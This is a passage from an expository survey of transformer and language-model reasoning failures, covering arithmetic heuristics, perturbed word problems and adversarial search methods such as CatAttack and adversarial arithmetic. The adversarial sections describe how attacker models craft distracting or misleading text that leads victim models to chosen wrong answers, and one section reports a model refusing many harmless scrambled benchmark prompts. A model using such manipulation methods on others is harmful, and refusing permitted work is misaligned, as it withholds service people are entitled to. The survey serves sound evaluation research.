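Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, found an even clearer family of failures. Their task comes from the Collatz sequence in number theory. The calculation starts with an odd number n and keeps replacing it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even. It then keeps halving until the result is odd. Starting from 7, this gives 7, 11, 17, 26, 13, so the answer is 13. In this example, the first loop runs three times and the second runs once.

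Fifty-six transformers were trained on about 300 million examples each, with numbers written in a different base for each model, from 2 to 57. Accuracy ranged from 25 percent in base 3 to 99.7 percent in the best bases, such as 24 and 32.

Despite this range, all the networks learned the binary endings of n in the same order, one at a time. These last few digits determine how many times each loop runs. The networks scored above 95 percent on numbers with endings they had learned and below 1 percent on the rest. The base-11 network had learned only the endings 001 and 1011, which cover a quarter and an eighth of odd numbers, so its accuracy was 37 percent.

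In more than 90 percent of failures, the network did the arithmetic correctly but ran a loop the wrong number of times. It usually ran the longest loop it had learned. A tester who knows this can predict which numbers will fail and often what the wrong answer will be.

### Scattered errors in remembering one bit

Other near-perfect networks fail less predictably. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tests transformers on a task that requires remembering a single bit. The input is a series of instructions, each paired with a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" does nothing, and after "read" the model must output the last bit stored. For example, after write 0, ignore 1 and read, the answer is 0.

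The team trained on sequences of 256 instructions, about 80 percent of which were "ignore", with the rest split evenly between "write" and "read". Their main network had six layers and 19 million parameters. It made no errors on about 26,500 reads in new sequences of the same kind. They then tested it on sequences of the same length that were either sparse (98 percent "ignore") or dense (10 percent "ignore").

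Any of these sequences could have appeared in training, but many were extremely unlikely. With the training mix, the chance that the previous 100 instructions contain no "write" is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 27 in a million. With the sparse mix, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent.

The transformers made occasional errors on both sparse and dense sequences. Error rates varied widely between networks that differed only in their random initialization and training examples. The rates also rose and fell during a single training run, even after the score on ordinary sequences had stopped changing. In one network that the team checked, the errors weren't concentrated at any particular distance between the "write" and the "read".

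The LSTM, an older type of network, reads one instruction at a time and updates an internal memory. It made no errors on the rare sequences in any of 100 training runs, with a twentieth as much training data. A two-layer transformer can also solve the task perfectly in principle, but ordinary training doesn't reliably find that solution.

One likely cause is the way attention works. Attention gives each earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to one. If 250 irrelevant positions each get a weight of 0.002, together they take half of the total. This could explain errors in long stretches without a "write", but not errors on dense sequences, where the last "write" is usually close. Liu and colleagues show that attention focused on a single position can also pick the wrong one, unless the network's parameters meet an exact condition.

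The team tried many remedies on thousands of transformers:

- More training data of the same kind, longer training and larger networks had modest and mixed effects. Some changes improved results on sparse sequences but made them worse on dense ones.
- Randomly setting half of the numbers in the token embeddings to zero during training cut errors on sparse sequences about a hundredfold.
- Rewarding attention that focused on few positions cut errors about tenfold. Some of these networks then focused confidently on the wrong "write".
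- Training on sparse and dense sequences worked best, and 6 of 25 runs made no errors that the team could detect.

By then the networks had trained on the same kinds of sequence that the team used to test them, so that last result doesn't show how they would handle another unusual mix.

### What structured and scattered failures suggest

The carry and Collatz failures each follow a simple rule, which suggests each network uses a compact heuristic that stops working at a definite point. The one-layer adder lacks the same concept as the imaginary machine in the first section.

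The flip-flop errors are harder to interpret. The transformers answered most reads correctly even on sparse sequences, so saying that they lack the idea of the most recent "write" would be misleading. They may follow roughly the right procedure but carry it out unreliably, or they may use many overlapping heuristics that cover almost every case and leave irregular gaps. Scattered errors alone don't show which explanation is right. They also give a tester little help in constructing the next failure, so measuring error rates on several kinds of input is more useful than studying single examples.

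Errors may also look scattered only because nobody has found the property that predicts them. If Charton and Narayanan had sorted their errors by the size of the number, they might have seen no pattern. But the large differences between training runs are evidence against a single hidden rule behind the flip-flop errors. The adder's weakness, however, reappeared in a newly trained network.

### Arithmetic heuristics inside language models

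Each of these networks was trained on a single task. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how general language models, mainly Llama3-8B, do arithmetic. They used short problems such as 226 − 68, with numbers small enough for the model to read each one as a single token.

In the second half of the network, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5 percent of the total, were enough to produce correct answers. The team could match 91 percent of these units to a simple rule. For example, one unit responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even.

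The rules can give the answer only in combination. For example, a rule favoring the range from 150 to 180 would leave 31 whole numbers. A rule favoring numbers ending in 8 would narrow these to 158, 168 and 178, and a rule favoring another range could then single out 158. When the team disabled all the units for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, while accuracy on other problems fell less.

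Nikankin and colleagues then compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the failed problems matched more units, although the researchers had suspected that too few rules applied to them. The matching units gave slightly less total support to the right answer. This suggests that failures come from many weak preferences adding up to a wrong answer, which would produce irregular gaps instead of one clear family of failures. The difference and the sample were both small, though.

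The result may also depend on how the models' tokenizers split numbers. The addition method taught in school works digit by digit, which is difficult when one token contains several digits. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* presents its carry mechanism as compatible with the heuristics that Nikankin's team found, because the language models that team studied never trained on a format with a separate position for the carry.

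### Carries close to a threshold

Errors can also be predictable in where they occur but random in whether they occur. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied the language model Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. They describe the carry into a column with a single number, the *carry potential*:

carry potential = (first column to the right)/10 + (second column)/100 + (third column)/1,000 + …

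Each term uses the sum of the digits in that column, and rounding the potential down gives the carry. For the thousands digit of 445 + 555, the potential is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 1, so the carry is 1. For 445 + 554, the potential is 0.999, so the carry is 0.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this potential with a small random error and then rounds it. If so, most mistakes should be off by one and occur where the potential is close to a whole number, which is what they found. Long runs of nines bring the potential extremely close to a whole number, so they would be hard for this method as well as for the one-layer adder.

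Small probes could often read the correct digit from the model's activations even when the model wrote the wrong one, and a method that compared two such readings corrected many of the errors. These mistakes therefore look more like a failure to use information the model had than a missing concept.

Larger models show a similar pattern. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. In most errors, the model either shifted one number sideways before adding or made a *close carry* error, in which it carried from a column that added to 9 or failed to carry from one that added to 10. These two kinds accounted for 88 percent of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 63 percent by GPT-5 and 92 percent by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

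The shifting errors partly depended on how the models read numbers. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Close carry errors behaved more like independent events. If a model independently misses each close carry with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 86 percent when p = 1 percent and n = 15. This formula fitted some models well, but several were more accurate at the last close carry than it predicted.

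The rounding explanation doesn't seem to extend to multiplication. When *Close enough?* (2026) applied it to two-digit multiplication by Qwen3.5-2B, the explanation predicted the error rates less accurately than assuming a constant error rate did.

### A formula for accumulated errors

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tried to predict how accuracy falls as a task gets longer. They assume that small attention errors accumulate over the input, and that the model gives a wrong answer once their combined size crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable parameters: r, a noise rate, and q, roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong. If c is the length of the task and q is 2, the formula simplifies to

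accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this curve, using r = 0.0001, to one where each step has the same independent chance of error. Both start from the same accuracy at length 50.

| Length | Accumulated errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 96% |
| 200 | 22% | 93% |

Under the accumulation model, accuracy stays high on short tasks and then drops sharply as tasks get longer. On this account, the transformer follows the same procedure throughout, but with growing noise, whereas other researchers had interpreted such drops as a collapse of reasoning.

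Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspected that the model was switching between methods as the numbers got longer. When they told the model to follow a fixed procedure, the formula fitted its results.

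A good fit is only modest evidence for the proposed cause, because a formula with two adjustable parameters can match many falling curves. A version in which errors accumulate more slowly fitted about as well. The formula also predicts how many inputs of a given length will fail, but not which ones. A completely predictable flaw can produce the same steady decline with length. For example, an adder that always lost carries after two columns would fail on about 1 percent of random five-digit sums and about a fifth of random fifty-digit sums.

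## Rewritten reasoning problems for language models

To solve a word problem, a model has to work out which calculation to do. Researchers test this step by rewriting problems with known answers. If a model solves the original only because the problem resembles a familiar example, the right change should make the model fail. A tester can also find such changes by querying the model repeatedly, but the researchers discussed here wrote theirs in advance.

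### Results from 2026

By early 2026, leading models could usually handle changes to a problem that didn't affect the mathematics, but they were much worse at noticing when a problem had no valid answer.

In the best-known test of this kind, from 2024, adding one irrelevant statement to school arithmetic problems made every model tested much less accurate. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, describes a new version of the test, run in March 2026 on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Accuracy again dropped sharply at first, but after the researchers removed every added statement that might reasonably affect the answer, the drop shrank to between 0 and 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

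In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They used 13 methods, such as reversing the order of the words, and nearly always told the model how to undo the scrambling. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47 percent for Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52 percent, mainly because it refused many of the scrambled prompts, so its result doesn't show whether it could have solved those problems.

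Some of the other losses came from unscrambling the text. Gemini solved 99 percent of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth across a grid, but 65 percent when the same text ran up and down. The mathematics was identical, so these failures are weak evidence of a gap in mathematical reasoning.

Models show a similar difference when problems are simply reworded. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested 34 models on reworded high-school problems. Accuracy fell 9 to 11 percent for smaller models, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were comparatively stable.

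Larger drops still turn up on single problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that rephrasing one geometry problem cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100 to 60 percent, and that typos in another problem cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60 to 30 percent. The paper presents these as examples, not averages. All its percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten attempts at each version. If so, chance alone would produce a gap as large as GPT-5.2's about 1 time in 11, and one as large as Gemini's more than 1 time in 3.

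### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues introduced the 2024 test in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. Rules for filling the blanks ensured, for example, that the answer was a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each problem, 5,000 in all, and reviewed ten from each template by hand.

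Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions. Gemma2-9B fell from 87 to 79 percent, but GPT-4o scored about 95 percent on both. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The team suggested that some models had seen the original problems during training, and that language models in general imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

Harder arithmetic could instead explain the drop in accuracy. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* estimates the effect for two small models. Phi-3.5-mini would do all three calculations correctly 86.6 percent of the time with numbers close to the original, and 82.1 percent of the time with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall drop of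 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B, the estimated gap is only 0.8 points.

Mirzadeh's team checked the calculations in Gemma2-9B's written solutions. The model got 98.9 percent of them right on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the new versions. In a problem with four calculations, this difference would lower the chance of getting them all right from about 95.7 to 93.4 percent. Arithmetic errors could therefore explain only about 2 points of Gemma's 8-point drop.

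Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the numbers in the new versions are larger overall. They retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. In four of those, the change was no longer significant after they adjusted for the size of the numbers.

They also varied the form of the answer to separate possible causes. Phi-2 no longer did worse on the new versions when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic. Gemma-2b no longer did worse when it listed the given quantities first, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. Learned patterns remained the best available explanation for only two models. All 20 models are small and old by current standards, but the results show that the same drop in score can have different causes in different models.

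### Whether a drop is larger than chance

Suppose a model solves 95 of 100 original problems and 90 of their variants. A tester needs the results for each pair to judge whether the changes caused the five-point drop.

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 88 | 7 |
| Original wrong | 2 | 3 |

In 91 pairs, the model did equally well on both versions, so only the other nine can show which version was harder for it. If the changes made no difference, each of these nine would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as seven to two is

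p = 2 × (36 + 9 + 1) / 2⁹ ≈ 0.18

Here 36, 9 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get exactly two, one or no gains among the nine pairs. If the changes had no effect on the model, a split at least this uneven would still occur nearly one time in five, so the drop is only weak evidence that the changes hurt the model, and it doesn't show that they were harmless either. With the same proportions in 200 pairs, p would be about 0.03.

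Reporting only the losses would make the result look worse. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), a study of 677 pairs, counts a "flip" when a model solves the original and then fails on the variant. By that measure, the model above has seven flips, and its two gains are not counted. Selecting problems that a model has solved once creates a similar bias. If the model has a 90 percent chance of solving each problem, it will fail on about a tenth of the selected ones when it tries them again unchanged. Testers can measure this effect by running the originals a second time or by including a harmless rewrite as a control.

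Fifty versions of one problem also provide much less information than 50 different problems, because a model that fails on one version will tend to fail on many of the others. Długosz and colleagues therefore calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole templates. Adding templates reduces this uncertainty more than adding versions of the same 100.

The post on ICLR Blogposts had only overall scores for the GSM-Symbolic models, so it could not compare results pair by pair. It found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models when each was analyzed separately. Three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did better. Taken together, the results provided weak evidence of a general decline.

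Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under these critics' assumptions, but reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a simple question should answer it correctly every time, whatever names it contains, so a true reasoner's results should hardly vary. This is a fair argument against the claim that a model carries out a general algorithm perfectly. But it doesn't show that the new names caused the errors, because a model that occasionally slips on all kinds of questions would produce the same variation.

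### An irrelevant clause

Mirzadeh's team also added statements that seemed relevant but had no effect on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

These clauses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9 to 63.1 percent. The best model in the study, o1-preview, dropped from 92.7 to 77.4 percent. The critics also found, using statistical tests, that every model did significantly worse. Giving the models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, often made little difference.

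The dispute is about wording. People usually mention a fact for a reason, so a model might sensibly assume that the small kiwis shouldn't count. The team never released this set of problems, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 945 questions and GPT-5.5 to judge whether each clause was irrelevant. GPT-5.5 approved only 117. One approved clause mentions unpaid days off in an earlier month than the one in the question. A rejected clause states that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". This plausibly changes his points total, so a test that kept the old answer could mark a correct response as wrong.

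The audit is good evidence that ambiguous wording caused most of the drop in the new test, but it used a language model as the judge. GPT-5.5 may have approved mainly the clauses that language models easily ignore, and rejected some that would have exposed a real weakness. This concern is less serious because Claude Opus, a more lenient judge, approved 36 percent of the clauses and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. People who hadn't seen the models' answers would be better judges, though. Also, with only 117 questions, a true drop of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

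Some of the original failures were on unambiguous problems. One problem lists the current prices of some school supplies and asks what Liam should pay now, adding that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10 percent off and answered $261.90.

A model could also pass this kind of test by ignoring every unusual statement. A tester can rule this out by pairing each irrelevant clause with a similar one that changes the answer. If Oliver throws away the five small kiwis and the question asks how many he has left, 185 is the correct answer.

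### A condition that defeats the familiar method

Suppose Alice has three brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and other leading models of the time did poorly on this sort of question, despite their high scores on standard tests. The models could answer similar control questions, so the researchers ruled out simple trouble with reading the text or the numbers. The obvious shortcut is to repeat the number of sisters in the question, which leaves Alice out. Failing to count her is a specific gap and doesn't show that a model can't reason about anything else.

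Researchers can also change a rule that people normally assume in a task. In base nine, for example, 27 + 62 = 100, because each column carries at nine instead of ten. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compares ordinary tasks with versions that follow unfamiliar rules. The comparison covered 11 tasks and models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023). The models did much worse under the unfamiliar rules but usually better than chance, so they had at least some general ability to do the tasks.

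The researchers separately checked whether each model understood the new rule. GPT-4 usually passed, so a misunderstanding can't explain most of its drop, but lack of practice still might explain it. Someone who knows how base nine works will make more mistakes in it than in base ten, which is a difference in performance rather than competence.

For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve PhD students wrote two variants of each of 279 difficult competition problems, making equally small changes in both. The "simple" variant has a new answer but needs the same method as the original. The "hard" variant looks almost the same as the original but needs a different and more difficult method.

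In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit next to one another is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three are chosen in a specific order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third. This puts the second person in the middle, which happens for a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

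| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The two strongest models did about as well on the simple variants as on the originals, so they hadn't just memorized the answers. Their results on the hard variants are more difficult to interpret because those problems are harder than the originals. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote problems to make them harder, and even GPT-5 did worse. A solver with every necessary concept could also do worse on such a test.

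For this reason, Huang's team read some of the wrong answers. In a sample of 20 errors by o1-mini, they attributed 40 percent to using the old method or the old conditions, compared with 25 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These errors are much better evidence of a gap than the overall drop, but the samples are small. The true share for o1-mini could plausibly be from about 20 to 60 percent.

The errors also weren't consistent. When the team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the round-table variant 20 times, it was right half the time, and only about three of its ten mistakes came from falling back on the original problem. It could evidently take the order into account but didn't do so reliably.

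The same study contains a clear case of memorization. Some of the original problems came from a public training set and the rest from the matching test set. An older model, MetaMath-13B, solved 32 percent of the original training problems but only 5 percent of the original test problems. After simple changes to the training problems, its accuracy on them fell to 7 percent. By contrast, o1-mini solved 94 percent of the original training problems and 95 percent of the original test problems.

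### A problem with no answer

A tester can make a problem unsolvable by removing a fact it needs or by adding one that contradicts the rest. The model should then identify the flaw.

*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) produces such problems by having a language model insert a planned contradiction into a contest problem. DeepSeek-R1 then tries to find the contradiction. If DeepSeek-R1 fails, it is given the plan and checks whether the contradiction is real. Without this second step, the set would contain only contradictions that a model can already find without the plan. The researchers also checked the final test set by hand.

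In *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a test from 99 submissions they had rejected while collecting new research-level mathematics problems. Each one contradicted itself, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer, and a model got credit only if it identified the flaw. The table compares the results with the same models' scores on 340 difficult problems that do have answers, averaged over three attempts.

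| Model | Valid problems solved | Flaws identified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% |

GLM-5 found the most flaws, although it solved less than a third as many of the valid problems as Gemini 3 Pro. A model's skill at solving problems is evidently a poor guide to whether it will find flaws in them.

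These results don't show that the models lack the concept of a contradiction. The models may treat each problem as solvable, as students do in an exam, or they may lack the subject knowledge needed to detect the flaw. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't include corrected versions of the flawed problems for comparison.

Unsolvable variants of solvable problems are more informative. Štefánik and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3.5 always solved the original problem, so it had enough mathematical knowledge for that version, but it handled the unsolvable version correctly only 10 percent of the time. Researchers could test the model again with a warning that the problem may be flawed. If it then found the flaw, it probably failed before because it assumed that every problem has an answer. The test should also include valid problems, just as a retest of a repaired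 Go program should include safe rings.

Scoring rules can also affect the result. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) grades a model by its final position, so a model that points out a contradiction and then returns to solving the problem counts as having treated it as solvable. This rule suits a test of whether models stop, but it would undercount how often they notice the flaw.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

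In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers gave models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers compared models that write out long reasoning with similar models that don't. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better. Long reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both types fell to zero. The researchers concluded that both types have the same fundamental limitations.

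*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) disputes this conclusion, partly because the length of a model's answer is limited. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. If each move takes ten tokens to write, the solution for 15 disks needs about 330,000 tokens, so a model with a limit of 64,000 would fail even with the correct procedure. Asking for a short program that prints the moves would avoid this problem.

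Some of the puzzles were also impossible. In the river-crossing puzzle, a boat that holds three people can't take six or more pairs across without breaking the rules, but the scoring program still counted the models' answers as failures.

The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty too. The Tower of Hanoi has a long solution that follows a simple repeating procedure, while a puzzle with a much shorter solution may require a lot of searching. The chance of making a mistake also grows with the length of the solution. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time would complete the 1,023-move solution for 10 disks without a mistake only about 36 percent of the time.

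These objections invalidate the zero scores on impossible puzzles and on puzzles whose solutions didn't fit within the limit. They don't explain failures on small, solvable puzzles with short answers, so only those failures could support a claim about missing concepts.

### Separating the explanations

A drop on rewritten problems can have several causes at once, and each makes different predictions that a tester can check.

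| Possible cause | What to expect | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized answers | A drop on published problems but not on new ones | Write new problems of matched difficulty, then make variants of both |
| Harder arithmetic | More errors with larger numbers | Keep the numbers small, or let the model use a calculator or write code |
| Ambiguous wording | Wrong answers that fit another reasonable reading | Have people judge the wording without seeing the model's answers |
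| Trouble with the format | Empty answers, refusals or answers cut short | Count these separately and allow another form of answer |
| Missing concept | The same wrong step in many wordings and settings | Predict that step in advance and include equally difficult controls |

Unpublished problems are especially useful for detecting memorization. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), researchers who controlled for leaked problems in earlier retests attributed part of the drop to memorization. Half of the 180 problems in the competition that Štefánik and colleagues are organizing had never appeared online. If a model also does worse on variants of these, memorization of the originals can't be the cause. The model may still have memorized a method and applied it where it doesn't work, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with the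 round table, so the tester also has to read the wrong answers.

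## Searching for text that makes a language model reason wrongly

Unlike a test with the fixed variants in the previous section, a search uses the model's answers to decide what to try next. The search can therefore adapt to one model's weaknesses, but it also tries many texts, so the model is more likely to make an ordinary mistake that the tester may wrongly attribute to the text.

### The attacker-model loop

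*Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) built such a search from three language models: a rewriter, a checker and the model under attack. The search started from problems that the model under attack had already solved.

1. The rewriter rewords the problem or adds a detail, while trying to keep the answer the same.
2. The victim answers the new version.
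3. The checker decides whether the problem still has the same meaning and whether the victim's answer is wrong.
4. If both are true, the search stops. Otherwise the rewriter sees the answer and the verdict, and tries again.

Five of these conversations run in parallel with up to three attempts each, so the victim answers at most 15 versions of a problem. The rewriter chooses its own tricks, and giving it a list of 14 did not help it find more failures.

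In one problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60 percent of the price, for a total of $64. The rewriter added a $10 vase and asked for the cost of the glasses, "ignoring the cost of the vase". Llama-3-8B correctly calculated $64, but then added the vase and answered $74.

The search needs a reliable checker, because the easiest way to make a model appear to fail is to change the problem's correct answer. When people reviewed failures that the checker had approved, they agreed with 98 percent of them. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a stricter rule, in which five copies of a judge model must approve a rewritten problem unanimously, twice in a row. People then audit a tenth of the accepted problems, which is still useful because five copies of one model may all misread a problem in the same way.

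With up to 15 attempts per problem, the search made Llama-3-8B fail on 64 percent of the school problems it had solved. With up to 50 attempts, this rose to 88 percent. These figures depend on the search budget and are not failure rates.

Adapting the text to the model being tested also isn't always better than using a good fixed set of problems. With the same number of attempts, a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1 (trained to imitate its answers) failed on 62 percent of problems under the search, but on 84 percent with GSM-Plus, a fixed set that people helped to write.

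### Early attacks on word problems

Researchers had misled question-answering programs with added text well before this. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) identified the words that one program relied on most and put them into empty phrases around the questions. Four such phrases together cut its accuracy from 33.5 to 3.3 percent. Phrases made from words it didn't rely on cut accuracy only to 27.1 percent, so the extra text alone did not cause most of the drop. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) used gradients to find short texts that worked on many inputs and partly transferred to other models.

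Kumar, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Math Word Problem Solvers*, attacked networks that turn word problems into equations. Their program generated up to seven paraphrases of each sentence and discarded any that attached a number to the wrong person or object. It then tried combinations of the remaining paraphrases until the network gave a wrong equation. The program used the network's answers only to choose among paraphrases it had already generated.

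One paraphrase reads "Tim has got 5 books. There are 7 books in Mike's possession." When asked how many books they have, a network answered 5 × 5. On one test set, the paraphrase search reduced the best network's accuracy from 83.7 to 25.5 percent, and moving the question to the start reduced it to 35.6 percent. After the team retrained the network on such examples and attacked it again, it scored 42.3 percent on paraphrases and 54.9 percent on problems with the question moved. Retraining helped, but most of the weakness to paraphrases remained.

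Human reviewers found that only about 86 percent of the altered problems led to the same equation as the original. The team removed unsuitable examples by hand.

### Adversarial arithmetic

In *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) had language models write arguments for false sums. They showed an attacker model the problem 2 + 2 = Z, a blank, and the conclusion that 2 + 2 = 5, and asked it to fill in the blank. They tested each argument on a victim model and kept those that produced the chosen wrong answer. One successful argument adds 2 and 2 to get 4, "sets" 4 equal to 5, and concludes that Z is 5.

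The team found successful attacks on every model it tried, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. GPT-4 wrote the most effective attacks, and the Claude models resisted best. Larger PaLM 2 models weren't clearly safer than smaller ones. Getting a model to give one particular wrong answer was almost as easy as getting any wrong answer, so the wrong answers usually came from following the attack's argument rather than from general confusion. Successful attacks also tended to work again when the team reran them.

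Some of these inputs are questionable counterexamples. One attack states that 2 + 2 = Z, repeats the line "Z=10" many times, and ends with a request for the value of Z. The text contradicts itself, so 10 is a defensible answer. A version that ends with a request for the value of 2 + 2 is fairer.

Freeman's team then used reinforcement learning to train a PaLM 2 model to resist the generated attacks. The original model preferred the wrong answer almost as soon as "Z=10" appeared, while the retrained model did so only after the line had appeared thousands of times. The training also weakened most of the team's hand-written attacks, which had nearly always worked before. However, one that used philosophical argument still worked, and changing a few characters at the end of a prompt could make others work again. Too much of this training also made the model worse at copying text.

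### CatAttack

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would mislead a model on any mathematics problem. Because thousands of trials on a reasoning model are expensive, they ran their search, CatAttack, on the cheaper DeepSeek V3 and then tried the successful prompts on DeepSeek R1. The attacker, GPT-4o, could add text before or after a problem but could not change the original words, and it had up to 20 attempts.

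CatAttack made V3 fail on 574 of the 1,618 problems it had solved, and R1 also failed on 114 of those altered problems. Human reviewers found that only 60 percent of these had kept their original meaning, and R1's answer disagreed with the human solution in about 80 percent of those. By these figures, roughly 55 of the 114 were real counterexamples.

Even the paper's printed examples need checking. In one, Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's weight. The paper reports that a model's answer for Bob's weight changed from 171.43 to 160 after the attack, but 160 is correct.

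The team picked three problem-independent sentences from the successful attacks: advice to save 20 percent of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They added each sentence to 225 problems and ran each modified problem six times. The table shows the error rate with each sentence as a multiple of the usual rate, assuming the paper reports the results in the order it introduces the sentences.

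| Model | Savings advice | Cat fact | Suggested answer | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.94 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.83 |

On this reading, the cat fact had no effect on R1, although the paper's summary says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

The best-known result is that R1's errors tripled, from 1.5 to 4.5 percent, but this increase could come entirely from giving the model three chances to err. The 4.5 percent figure counts a problem if any of the three sentences misled the model. If R1 has a 1.5 percent chance of error on each attempt, three attempts at the unchanged problem would include an error about 4.4 percent of the time (1 − 0.985³). The results for single sentences are better evidence but also uncertain, because 1.5 percent of 225 problems is only three or four.

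The sentences also made answers longer. R1's answer was more than twice its original length in 16 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for OpenAI's o1 and 6 percent for o3-mini. Answer length also varies between runs of an unchanged problem, so these figures need a baseline, as the error rates do.

On one geometry problem, R1 correctly answered 61 in 2,346 tokens without the added text. With added text suggesting 175, it used 16,420 tokens, ran into contradictions, and finally chose 175 because the problem seemed to suggest it.

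### Reasoning models in 2026

By 2026, harmless additions had little effect on leading models, but plausible false reasoning could still mislead them. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash remained at least 99 percent accurate when the researchers inserted unnecessary steps into the reasoning. The researchers used fixed changes and did not search for ones that would cause errors.

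Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, trained an adversary to write misleading hints. One small model, Qwen3-4B, played both adversary and victim. During training, the victim attempted each problem eight times without a hint and eight times with one. The adversary's reward was

reward = share correct without the hint − share correct with it

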